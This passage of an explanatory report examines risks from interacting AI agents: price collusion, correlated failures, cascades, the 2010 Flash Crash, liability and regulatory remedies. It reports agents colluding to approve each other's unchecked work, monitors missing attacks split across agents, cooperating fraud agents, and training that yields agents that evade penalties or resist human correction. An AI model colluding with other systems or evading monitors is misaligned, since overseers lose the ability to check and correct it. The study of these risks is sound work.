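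AI could reduce those chances by making collusion harder to recognise. Human cartels leave traces such as meetings and messages, and their members may later confess. Competition law generally requires evidence of an agreement, and programs that only track one another's prices make no agreement. Many small markets could each become slightly less competitive without there being any document an investigator could use. This is a good reason to expect the economic harm to last, but only weak evidence that it will become catastrophic.

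Collusion could lead to catastrophe most directly among AI systems that are meant to check each other, rather than among those that set prices. It would weaken people's oversight of AI. But any disaster that followed would be a loss of control, so this possibility does little to support treating collusion as a separate category of catastrophic risk.

### Can designers prevent collusion?

Eric Drexler, known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in 2022 that collusion among AI systems depends on conditions that designers can control. He was disputing the belief, held by some people who worry about loss of control, that very capable systems would inevitably collude, making it hopeless to use one to check another. In his view, designers decide how many systems take part, how different they are, what they remember and how they can communicate. Designers can also reward a system for exposing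 the others. He also argued that secret collusion needs nearly all the systems to cooperate, so one system that gains more from honesty can ruin it.

The pricing example shows why this could work. If the three firms meet only once, they have no later profit to lose, so undercutting always pays. Undercutting also pays whenever the chance of another round is below two thirds, even if the firms are perfectly patient.

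Rewards for exposing a cartel can work even when the firms expect to meet again. Suppose *d* is 0.9. Each firm's future profits from sharing the market are then worth 3,000. A firm that undercuts the others gains only about 667 more in the current round than it would by sharing, so it prefers to keep sharing. If it could also collect a reward of more than 2,333 for exposing the cartel, it would do better to betray the others. That reward is about seven rounds of its share, but it may never have to be paid, because firms that expect such a betrayal may never form a cartel.

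The evidence for variety among agents as a safeguard against collusion is weaker. Keppo and colleagues found that differences between agents often reduced collusion. When one agent had less access to its rival's past prices, the pair charged 7% above the competitive level instead of 22%. But pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the larger one led and the smaller one followed.

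In Lee's experiment, mixing models from different companies did not reduce collusion overall. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than expected from the single-model markets, because Gemini started with high prices and the other models stayed just below them. Only the market with one agent from each of the four companies was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

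Memory and incentives seem to matter more. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that had learned to approve each other's work without checking it. When a newcomer replaced one of them, it joined in only if there was still a reward for doing so, whether or not it was the same model. Wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion every time, as did repairing the fault that had made honest checking impossible. These results fit Drexler's argument well, although the agents were far less capable than the systems he had in mind.

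Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to end in disaster, had made the main objection a few months before Drexler's essay. Sufficiently intelligent systems might not need messages, memories or repeated dealings to collude. If they could work out how the others reason, for example by studying their code, each could predict that the others would cooperate if it did. Two exact copies of a program could do this in a single round of the pricing game. If both are certain to make the same choice, they can only both charge 20 or both charge less, and they do better at 20. On this view, a designer who sets several such systems against one another may in effect have only one system.

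Today's models aren't reliable at this kind of coordination. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, the pair did worse at a game in which both had the same goal. Different models would also predict one another less well than copies would. But Yudkowsky's argument is about much more capable systems, so present failures can't rule it out, and it remains a reason not to rely on separation alone. Rewards for honesty are a better safeguard in principle, though they too could fail if the systems had a goal that outweighed the reward.

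Drexler's designer controls all the systems and wants to prevent collusion. A company that uses several AI systems to check one another is in roughly that position, so it has the means and a motive to stop them colluding. Collusion between pricing programs is harder to prevent, because no single company controls all the programs in a market and their owners profit when prices stay high. A petrol station whose margins have just risen by 28% has no reason to prevent collusion by wiping its program's memory.

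## Can failures between AI systems grow to catastrophic size?

Most of the harm from interaction between AI agents so far has been minor, such as higher petrol prices, spoiled code, lost sales and a jammed computer. To become a catastrophe, such a failure would have to grow. Many agents could fail at the same moment because they are alike, or one agent's failure could make others fail. Agents could also react to one another in a loop that turns a small disturbance into a large one. The basic mathematics of this growth is fairly simple, and people have long applied it to epidemics, power lines and markets. It is much harder to say whether anything would stop the growth in time.

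### A thousand agents and one mistake

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use an AI agent to order medicines, and each agent has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake on any given day. If the agents make mistakes independently, an average of ten hospitals get a wrong order each day, and the number is usually between 4 and 17. Now suppose the agents are identical and all face the same situation, such as a confusing notice from a manufacturer. Then no hospital gets a wrong order on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 hospitals get one on the remaining day.

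Both cases average ten mistakes a day. If each mistake cost $1,000 and the costs simply added up, it would hardly matter which kind of agent the hospitals used. But ten hospitals that run short of a drug can borrow it from their neighbours, which is impossible if all 1,000 run short at once.

Identical agents also give less warning. After 50 days, the independent agents will have made about 500 mistakes, so the hospitals will know they have a problem. There is a 60% chance that the identical agents will have made none, and a manager who saw that perfect record might stop checking the orders.

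One remedy is to use several different models. Suppose the hospitals use five models, with 200 copies of each, and that copies of the same model always fail together but the five models fail independently.

| The 1,000 agents | Average mistakes per day | Chance that more than 50 fail on one day | Chance that more than 300 fail on one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 10 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
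| Five models, 200 copies each | 10 | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| All identical | 10 | 1% | 1% |

Using five models makes it nearly five times as likely that more than 50 hospitals will fail together, because any of the five could go wrong, but it makes a failure of more than 300 hospitals only a tenth as likely. Variety therefore helps most against the largest failures, which are the ones that matter for catastrophe. In practice it would help less than the table shows, since companies train their models on much of the same text and the models probably share some of their mistakes.

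### How alike are real agents?

Anthropic found that copies of a model often make the same choice even when they have many options. In one experiment, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, several agents each wrote a short story on any subject they liked, and more than one chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, over half the agents chose one of the same two kinds of program. Agents working on similar projects also ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

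These choices were harmless, and 12 of the 30 agents picked other names, so the all-or-nothing hospital case is extreme. Anthropic also expects agents in the real world to vary more than its own did, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. It still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation.

Agents that behave alike can cause trouble even if none of them makes a mistake, as when Anthropic's agents jammed a shared computer system with 2.4 million requests. Ten programs each sending 30 requests a second would reach that total in little more than two hours. A single agent sending requests at that rate would have been a minor nuisance.

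Central banks worry about the same pattern in markets. In the speech *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, argued that central banks must keep the next technological surprise from becoming a test of financial stability. According to The Next Web's *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026), the fear is that trading agents will all respond to the same signal in the same way at once, without any of them acting irrationally. The million agents that each move their owner's savings out of a troubled bank would be responding in this way.

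### How one failure leads to another

Failures can also spread between agents that have little in common. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists "cascading reliability failures" among six ways a group of agents can fail. For example, one hospital's agent might wrongly report that a drug is running out. Some agents that receive the report might believe it and pass on false figures of their own, which would mislead others.

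Let R be the number of further failures that each failure causes on average. The first failure causes R more, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

The expected total is 2 if R is 0.5, 10 if R is 0.9 and 100 if R is 0.99. If R is 1 or more, the expected total keeps growing until the cascade runs out of agents or somebody intervenes. Epidemiologists use a similar number to judge whether a disease will spread.

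Small changes matter a great deal when R, the average number of further failures that each failure causes, is close to 1. If each agent reports to 20 others, and its failure has a 4.5% chance of making each of them fail, R is 0.9. With 22 recipients R is 0.99, and with 23 it is above 1, but whoever adds the 23rd has no particular reason to think that connection is more dangerous than the others.

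A system can also be past the threshold and still look safe. If R is 1.1 and further failures occur at random, about 82% of cascades die out, so an operator who has seen several die out might conclude that they always do.

Speed makes it harder to intervene. If R is 2, a cascade needs about 20 rounds to reach a million agents. That takes nearly three weeks if each round lasts a day, and 40 seconds if each round lasts two seconds.

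More capable agents may be better at stopping false reports. Anthropic had an agent make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout sometimes lied, but the agent could catch the lies by comparing the scouts' overlapping reports. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Better checking of this kind would lower R.

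But an agent that distrusts everything would also ignore a true warning. In the experiment where agents had to pool private facts, most groups went wrong because they stuck with what their members already believed. Anthropic points out that making agents more sceptical in general would fix one of these problems and worsen the other.

### How the Flash Crash happened

The best-documented example of a feedback loop between programs is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), two American regulators investigated it together and released their findings that September.

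Share prices were already falling that day because of worries about European government debt. A fund manager wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose price follows an index of large American companies. The manager used a program that sold contracts at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

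| Time (pm) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program began to sell. Fast automated traders absorbed the first contracts. |
| 2:41 | The fast traders began to sell heavily too. Volume rose, so the program sold faster. |
| 2:44 | The fast traders passed contracts back and forth, because too few other investors wanted them. |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's safety system paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover. |
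| 2:51 | The program stopped, after selling into a rising market for several minutes. |

By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Investors who weren't seeking a quick profit had sold a net 80,000 in total, while similar buyers had bought only about 50,000. The remaining 30,000 went to traders who didn't want to keep them.

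The program's instructions created a loop, because every time the fast traders resold a contract, the volume went up and the program sold more. If each contract changed hands *n* times within a minute of the program selling it, each sale would lead the program to sell 0.09 × *n* more contracts in the next minute. That number works like R in a cascade. If *n* is 5, it is 0.45 and the effect soon fades, but if *n* is 12, it is 1.08 and each round of sales leads to a larger one.

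Delayed information added to the confusion. From 2:44, the New York Stock Exchange's public quotes for 1,665 securities lagged by 5 to 20 seconds or more, while its private feeds lagged by an average of 0.008 seconds. ForexLive's *CFTC-SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010) also cites Bloomberg data showing that the fall erased $862 billion from the value of American shares in 20 minutes. Most of that value returned the same afternoon.

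The crash comes close to a pure case of failure between systems. The fund manager's program followed its instructions, and the manager had nothing to gain from a collapse in the price. The program also can't have caused the crash alone, since it kept selling for more than five minutes after the pause while prices rose. However, US authorities later charged a British trader, saying his fake orders had contributed to the imbalance that day. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders, but how much his orders mattered is disputed.

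A five-second pause could end a fall of this size because a pause stops the resales that feed the loop and gives buyers with other strategies time to notice that prices are low. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee concluded the pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke at the same time. Regulators also sought comments on a plan to pause trading in individual shares that moved 10% or more within five minutes, according to Compliance Week.

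### Could a market crash become a catastrophe?

A fall in share prices doesn't destroy any factories or crops, so to cause a catastrophe it would have to ruin the banks and payment systems that people rely on to buy food and pay wages.

Debt makes this more likely. Suppose a fund has $100 of its own money and borrows $400 to buy shares worth $500. If the shares fall by 6%, they are worth $470, and the fund has only $70 of its own left. To get back to holding five times its own money, it must sell about a quarter of its shares, leaving $350 worth. If many funds do this together, prices fall further and they all have to sell again. AI agents could start such a spiral or speed it up, but people have produced similar spirals without them.

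The Bank of England found in July 2026 that borrowing in equity markets had increased significantly, but that the UK financial system had stayed resilient through geopolitical shocks, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026). The Bank indicated in its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that firms' use of advanced AI did not yet threaten the financial system as a whole, but that the risk was likely to increase, "potentially rapidly".

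The Bank of England is running simulations to test whether AI agents would herd together in a crisis and worsen a sell-off, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). It is also researching "kill switches" for trading agents, according to OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026). A kill switch that stopped only some agents could remove buyers while sellers carried on. In 2010, many automated traders shut themselves down when prices became erratic, which left even fewer buyers, and some shares briefly traded for a cent. Stopping the whole market is safer because it stops buyers and sellers together.

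Governments would still have powerful remedies in even a severe crash. They can close markets, cancel trades, guarantee deposits and lend to banks. AI agents could plausibly cause a deep recession, but a catastrophe would require most of these remedies to fail as well.

### Could agents bring down a power grid?

Supply and demand on a power grid have to match from second to second. When a line carries too much current, safety equipment disconnects it. The current then moves to other lines, which may overload in turn, so a blackout can spread much as a false report does.

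AI agents could cause a blackout without any of them making a mistake. Suppose a million electric cars have agents that charge them as cheaply as possible, and the price of electricity drops at midnight. If every car starts to draw 7 kilowatts at once, demand jumps by 7 gigawatts, about as much as seven large nuclear reactors produce. The grid of continental Europe keeps enough reserves to cope with a sudden loss of about 3 gigawatts of supply. If a blackout followed, it would be purely a failure of coordination, because each agent would have saved its owner money as intended.

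This problem is easy to solve. Britain already requires new home chargers to wait for a random time before they start, typically up to ten minutes, which spreads out the jump in demand. It would be harder to foresee every other signal that might set off a million agents at once.

Blackouts have usually been short, though. In 2003, a cascade that began in Ohio cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and most of them had power again within two days. The safety equipment that spreads a blackout by disconnecting lines also protects the lines from damage, so operators can reconnect them afterwards. For a blackout to last months, many large transformers would probably have to be destroyed, and these can take years to replace. An attack or a war seems more likely to cause that much damage than agents charging cars.

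### Why warning systems are more dangerous

A nuclear war can't be reversed, so a failure in military warning systems would not need to grow much to be catastrophic. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and ground radar had not confirmed the launch.

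Armed forces reduce this danger by checking warnings against a different kind of sensor. Suppose satellites and radar each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm each day. If the alarms are independent, both will occur on the same day about once in 2,700 years. But if one AI model interprets both sets of data and the same flaw causes both alarms, they could occur together about once in three years. A commander would see two warnings and might not realise that one flaw had caused both.

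Warning systems on opposite sides can also react to each other. Suppose each side raises its alert level by 90% of any increase it sees on the other side. One unnecessary step then leads to ten steps in total across both sides. If each side matches the other's increases in full, the alert levels rise until they reach the maximum or someone stops the escalation. The AI models in Payne's simulated crises seldom backed down, which suggests that such agents might not stop it themselves.

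Two AI systems could start a war even if both worked as intended. The first step could be a routine exercise that the other side's system correctly detected and cautiously answered. A war that began with a false alarm would not be a pure case of failure between systems, because one system would have made an error. For now, the main protection is that people decide whether to launch, but this protects much less if they have only minutes to decide and all their information comes through similar models.

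### Will the next failure stop as well?

Sceptics can reasonably point out that people have contained every failure of this kind so far. The Flash Crash was over within an hour, Ohio's power was restored, and no false alarm has started a nuclear war. OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face by ending its tests. People also learn from these failures. Regulators, for example, proposed trading pauses for individual shares after the Flash Crash. And many feedback loops weaken as they grow, because low prices attract buyers and a cascade eventually runs out of agents to affect.

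AI agents will leave people less time to react to failures. This will matter most in areas that still move at a human pace, such as bank lending, purchasing and diplomacy, where a day's delay has often given somebody time to notice a mistake. It will matter less in financial trading, where the programs of 2010 were already far faster than any person, and much faster than a language model that needs several seconds to respond.

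Shared models are probably the more serious problem, because recovery depends on someone without the same fault. In 2010 prices recovered because some traders wanted to buy when others were selling. If nearly all traders relied on copies of one model, they might reach the same conclusion again during the five-second pause. Similarly, a region without power needs working telephones, fuel deliveries and help from its neighbours. If similar agents ran all of these as well as the grid, a single flaw could cut the power and hinder the people trying to restore it.

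Safeguards can also become part of the loop. In January 2016, China began to halt share trading for the day whenever prices fell by 7%. Investors who feared being unable to sell rushed to sell before the halt, which brought the halt closer. China suspended the rule within a week. Capable AI agents would understand such a rule at least as well as human investors do.

People may also become too dependent on agents to switch them off. One of the 272 experts in the survey feared that millions of agents would produce behaviour nobody intended, and that society would need them too much to "just turn it off" and find the cause. This seems a better reason for concern than speed alone. Pausing the market in 2010 stopped trading for five seconds, but a country that relied on agents for all its food deliveries could not pause them for a month.

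The fact that past failures were contained is therefore good evidence about systems that had slower or different parts to fall back on, but weaker evidence about systems that have replaced those parts with copies of the same few models.

### How experts rate the risk

The survey's experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew well. They did this in three rounds in late 2025 and could revise their answers after seeing what the others had written. Of the 272 experts, 109 reported expertise in multi-agent risks.

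The experts estimated a 5% to 10% chance that multi-agent risks would cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took practical precautions. Five other risks, including dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power, stayed above 10% even with those precautions. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, multi-agent risks were also not among the five with the most severe expected harm. Those five did include "competitive dynamics", meaning races between AI developers or countries. The experts gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe without new precautions and 7% with them.

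Even 5% in five years would be alarming, but the survey set a fairly low bar for catastrophe, counting any event that caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. If the fall in share values during the Flash Crash had been permanent, it would have been more than eight times the financial threshold, but nowhere near the deaths or decades of damage required by the stricter definition of catastrophe. Forecasting tournaments that set the bar at about 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% for AI catastrophes by 2030.

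The researchers also warn that specialists tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than practised forecasters do, and that people worried about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey. The ranking is probably more informative than the percentages. It suggests that people who study AI risks take the risks from interaction between AI systems seriously but expect more harm from several other sources. The 5% to 10% also covers more than pure cases of interaction failure, because the survey's definition of multi-agent risks includes new security weaknesses, which somebody would usually have to exploit deliberately.

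## What a separate category would change in testing, liability and regulation

Experts expect more harm from several other AI risks, so interaction between AI systems needs its own category only if having one would lead people to do something they don't do now. If companies would run the same tests, courts would hold the same people liable and governments would make the same rules either way, the dispute over the category is mostly about words. That is true for some remedies, but the category matters more for remedies that no single company could carry out.

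### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

A tester who examines an agent that charges an electric car when power is cheap will find that it waits until midnight and saves its owner money. Ten of these agents together do no harm either, but a million charging at once can cause a blackout. Examining one agent more closely would not reveal this problem, because the agent is the same however many there are, so someone also has to ask how many will be in use.

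Other harms depend on which agents interact. Ten models can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and customers will give each model many different instructions. No developer can test every combination, and developers seldom have access to their rivals' unreleased models. *Institutional AI* describes collusion as a harm that audits of single agents can't detect.

Monitoring has the same weakness. Anderson cites Makins and colleagues, who found that monitors that follow one agent at a time miss attacks split among several agents. Anderson also recommends a monitor from a different model family than the agents it watches, because the same flaw could otherwise affect both.

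Some useful tests are cheap to run, though. A developer could show a thousand copies of its model the same confusing notice and count how many make the same mistake, without letting them interact. Tests of collusion are harder to design. Hammond and colleagues want researchers to find out whether AI systems would collude in safety-critical settings, and which safety methods would fail if they did.

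### What developers test now

Developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety testing. In late August 2026, Anderson found that, apart from some basic tests of group abilities in the card for Claude Opus 5, the only multi-agent test in these cards was Vending-Bench Arena, the simulation of competing vending machines. Its results led Anthropic to change how it trained the next model.

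Later cards take account of the summer's incidents, but under existing headings. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of what models had done in cybersecurity tests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the November card under headings such as biological threats, hacking and agent safety. Agent safety includes influence campaigns, which are misuse, and prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in text that an agent will read. Such tests provide little evidence about how honest agents behave when their principals are rivals.

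Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle severe risks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. In 2025, several developers added manipulation, misalignment and the ability of models to copy themselves, but none of these additions is about interaction among AI systems.

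Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists collusion as one of seven areas of risk and reports a test of it. The researchers put 10 fraudulent agents and 100 ordinary ones on a simulated social network with private messages and payments. Fraudsters using the model DeepSeek-R1 cheated 41 of the 100 ordinary agents when they could cooperate and 17 when they had to work separately. Some posed as relatives or officials to make another fraudster's story more believable.

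The researchers told the agents to commit fraud, so this isn't a pure case. The figures also don't show how many people would fall for the same tricks, because the victims all used the same fairly weak model. But the researchers did measure what cooperation added, which they could not have done by testing one fraudster.

For some other areas, the researchers suggested a score below which a developer should take extra precautions. They did not suggest one for collusion, because the danger depends on the people and institutions around the agents as well as on the model. The new version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated five of the seven areas, but not collusion.

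### Who is liable when nobody was at fault?

If AI agents acting for a million savers emptied a troubled bank in one afternoon, the owner of a shop that lost its wage money might struggle to find anyone to sue. A court normally asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's action, and the bank would still have failed if any single saver had stayed. The court also asks whether the defendant was careless, but each agent did what a careful adviser might have done.

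Courts have found ways around missing evidence of cause before. In 1980, California's Supreme Court let women who had been harmed before birth by the drug DES sue its manufacturers, even though nobody could tell which company had made the pills each mother took. Each manufacturer could be held liable in proportion to its market share. This precedent is an imperfect fit for a pure multi-agent failure, because every manufacturer had sold a dangerous drug, while each AI agent would have been harmless alone.

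The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, may help some victims. It treats software as a product, and victims must prove that the product was defective but not that anyone was careless. Courts must also consider how other connected products could foreseeably affect the product. An agent that becomes dangerous when it meets other companies' agents might therefore count as defective even if it works well alone. However, the directive covers only death, injury and damage to property or data, so it would not help the shop owner or drivers who had overpaid for petrol.

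Another approach is to charge owners for the harm their agents contribute to, even if the owners were not at fault. Suppose an extra day's fishing earns one of the two companies on the lake $100 but reduces the value of future catches by $150, which the companies would have shared equally. The company loses $75 and is $25 ahead, so its agent sends the boat. Any charge above $25 would keep the boat in harbour.

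Economists have long recommended charging polluters for the harm they cause. Such charges work best when somebody can measure the harm and knows who contributed to it, which is difficult for harm that nobody foresaw. The threat of having to pay afterwards is also a weak protection against catastrophe, because no company could afford to compensate all the victims. For liability, a separate category would mainly be a reason to act before the harm occurs, through charges, insurance or safety rules.

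### Does the EU's code cover interaction?

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter must always assess four systemic risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), but interaction between AI systems isn't one of them.

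In an appendix on the sources of systemic risk, the code lists tendencies to collude with other AI systems, fail to coordinate with them and come into conflict with them. This covers all three failures that Hammond and colleagues describe, but treats them as causes of other risks, as people who compare interaction to drought would. Developers have to consider these tendencies when they look for further systemic risks, but unlike the four named risks, they don't automatically require a full assessment.

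If the code named interaction as a fifth risk, every developer that signed would have to decide how much of this risk was acceptable and test its models against that level. The Shanghai researchers had difficulty setting a threshold, which suggests that this would be hard to do well. The code also applies only to model developers, and to each of them individually. It does not cover a petrol company that chooses pricing software or a board that tells its agent to stop asking for approval.

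### How to tell agents apart

Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations by how far the agents answer to a common authority. One organisation may govern all the agents, several organisations may agree on rules for a shared marketplace, or the agents may meet on the open internet, where nobody is in charge. At each step, the organisation that runs an agent can do less on its own. Reid and colleagues list standards for agents' identity among the work that researchers and standards bodies still have to do.

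Most remedies depend on being able to identify agents. A computer system can limit each user to one request a second only if it can recognise a user who comes back under another name. Enforcing promises also depends on identity, since nobody can punish a betrayal without knowing who committed it. Because one owner can create a thousand agents, each agent's identity has to be traceable to its owner. This reduces privacy, especially if every shop and website can track a person's agent.

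Common technical protocols are further along. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) notes that MCP, which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to one another, are already in wide use. A draft standard would add limited, short-lived permissions for requests between agents. The paper also cites a test with six agents in which signed messages and other checks between agents cut the success rate of injected instructions from 31.2% to 4.2%.

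These protocols can deliver a message and perhaps prove who sent it, but two honest agents can still use them to start or end a price war.

### Circuit breakers and nuclear weapons

Stock exchanges offer a precedent for rules that apply to a whole system. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if a leading index falls by 7%, and they did so four times in March 2020. They don't have to find out first which trader caused the fall, or whether any trader did something wrong.

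Exchanges can halt trading because every order passes through them. Power grids and payment systems have similar points of control, but agents that bargain over the open internet do not. A government that wanted a circuit breaker for these agents would first have to create a point of control, for example by requiring large automated purchases of food or medicine to go through a registered market. It would also have to set the limit carefully, since China's 2016 stock market circuit breaker made people sell faster.

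Human control over nuclear weapons makes sense however one categorizes the risks, because it protects against a hacked AI system, a rogue one, and two obedient ones that react to each other. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use these weapons.

However, considering how AI systems interact suggests ways to strengthen the rule. Short deadlines and shared models can leave people in control only in name, so the rule would protect more if governments also kept their sources of warning independent and agreed on steps to give both sides more time.

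### Fines in a simulated market

Researchers have begun to test rules for whole groups of agents. In January 2026, an experiment from the *Institutional AI* project simulated a market in which two agents each decide how much of two products to sell, the same kind of market that Lin and colleagues' agents had divided up. The experiment paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with copies of themselves and with one another, and ran the market 90 times under each of three sets of rules.

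| Rules | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 71% |
| Written ban in the agents' instructions | 44% | 69% |
| Automatic monitoring and penalties | 6% | 24% |

The written ban had little effect overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. Under the third set of rules, a simple program checked the public sales figures for signs that the agents had divided the market. It first issued a warning, then took 35%, 75% or 100% of an agent's profit for the round, and as a last resort suspended the agent from the market. Agents that resumed competing could regain good standing. Over the 90 runs, the program imposed 427 fines but only 12 suspensions.

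The reasoning behind the penalties is that collusion stops paying when

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ gain from colluding

If collusion earns an agent an extra $300 and the chance of a penalty is one half, the penalty has to be at least $600 to deter collusion. This works on agents that pursue profit, even if they give no weight to customers' interests.

These are large effects, but the researchers measured collusion mainly by how concentrated and specialised sales were, and the program looked for the same signs. Both the researchers and the program might have missed agents that colluded in some other way. The agents' profits fell by 16%, but part of that drop came from the fines, so it's unclear how much customers would have gained. Real markets also have more than two sellers, who would have more time to learn what the program fails to detect.

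### Crime and punishment in a simulated town

Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested rules in a less orderly setting. Ten agents lived in a simulated town where they could work, talk and vote, but also steal, punch, intimidate one another and set fire to buildings. All of them used a Grok model, because a town of Grok agents had been the most violent in an earlier project. The researchers ran the simulation 79 times, each for two or three simulated days.

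In 18 runs, software refused every crime before it took effect, so the agents attempted 341 crimes and committed none. A milder version, more relevant to pure cases, allowed a limited number of each crime. In all 12 runs, the agents stayed within the limits because the software refused everything beyond them. The same method could enforce a quota on the lake, where no single catch does any harm, but it would also have to cover substitutes. In one run, agents that had used up the town's allowance for intimidation started punching instead.

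Punishment worked less well. In one study, any agent could report a crime from anywhere in the town. When the town kept a signed record of every action, it could prove 92% of the reports, compared with 42% when it relied on witnesses. There were fewer crimes with the record in four of five pairs of runs, but the worst offender carried on. This agent, whose instructions encouraged it to create conflict, committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 penalties. After a penalty, an agent typically committed another crime within one simulated hour.

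Penalties worked in the market because the agents there pursued profit and fines took it away. They didn't work in the town, where the worst offender seemed to treat a report as more of the conflict it sought. Crime in the town may also still have earned more points than it lost. A typical act of intimidation earned 80 points and a proven report took away 210, but agents reported only about a third of crimes, so the average penalty was about 69 points per crime. In another study, though, removing the rewards didn't clearly reduce crime, so the instructions probably mattered more than the rewards.

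The last study divided the agents among three organisations, one of which ran the town's software. When that organisation was honest, there were no crimes. When it cheated, its agents committed 71 crimes, and it rejected all 42 complaints about them and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against other organisations' agents. The same cheating achieved nothing when every organisation checked every action for itself.

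The researchers accept that this result largely follows from the design. Two of the three had also designed the protocol that did best, and the agents had no means of attacking it. But the study identifies a real problem with system-wide rules, which is that somebody has to run them. A dominant company that hosted the market for everyone's agents could do more damage than the agents it was supposed to restrain.

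### When one remedy feeds another problem

Training agents to avoid one failure can encourage another. OpenAI believes teamwork training made the agents that attacked Hugging Face too ready to cooperate. Anderson expects that competitive training may instead produce agents that exploit or fight one another. If developers reward each agent for its own contribution to a team, agents may take credit for others' work or hide their own so that nobody can copy it. Agents that learn to resist manipulation may hold their goals so firmly that they also resist correction by people.

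Adding a second model to penalise bad behaviour won't fully prevent it. As Anderson points out, if the behaviour still earns a high reward, training will favour agents that do it without getting caught.

Rules for whole markets involve similar trade-offs. A public record of every price would help a regulator find collusion, but it would also help collusion last by letting rivals notice a price cut immediately. One compromise would be to show the record to the regulator at once and to competitors a month later.

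If different teams work on miscoordination, conflict and collusion, each team may report success while making the others' problems worse, so someone has to test the same agents for all three. This risk is a better argument for a common category than any similarity among the failures.

### Should existing regulators and single-agent safety come first?

Many of these remedies don't need a new category. Competition authorities already investigate prices, central banks already worry about trading programs that all move the same way, and Britain required car chargers to start at random times without any general theory of AI agents. Single agents are also far from safe. Reid and colleagues, who study groups of agents, accept that researchers still disagree about how to control, or even describe, many failures of single agents. Since the best-known incidents involved misuse or agents that broke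 their limits, money spent on those problems would probably prevent more harm today.

That is a good argument about where most of the effort should go, but a weaker one for waiting. As Anthropic points out, people designed today's institutions on the assumption that oversight at human speed is enough. Technical standards are also hard to change once everybody depends on them. The designers of email didn't include a reliable way to check who sent a message, and decades later companies are still adding protections against forged ones. An identity system for agents would be much easier to introduce before billions of them are trading.

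Each existing regulator also sees only part of the system. A health regulator might approve an agent that orders medicines, an energy regulator one that balances the grid, and a transport regulator one that plans deliveries. All three decisions could be sensible, but no regulator would have a reason to notice if the agents were copies of one model. A register of the models behind essential services would reveal this, and it would cost very little compared with most safety research. A government could give that job to an existing regulator now, whether or not it treated the risk as a separate category.
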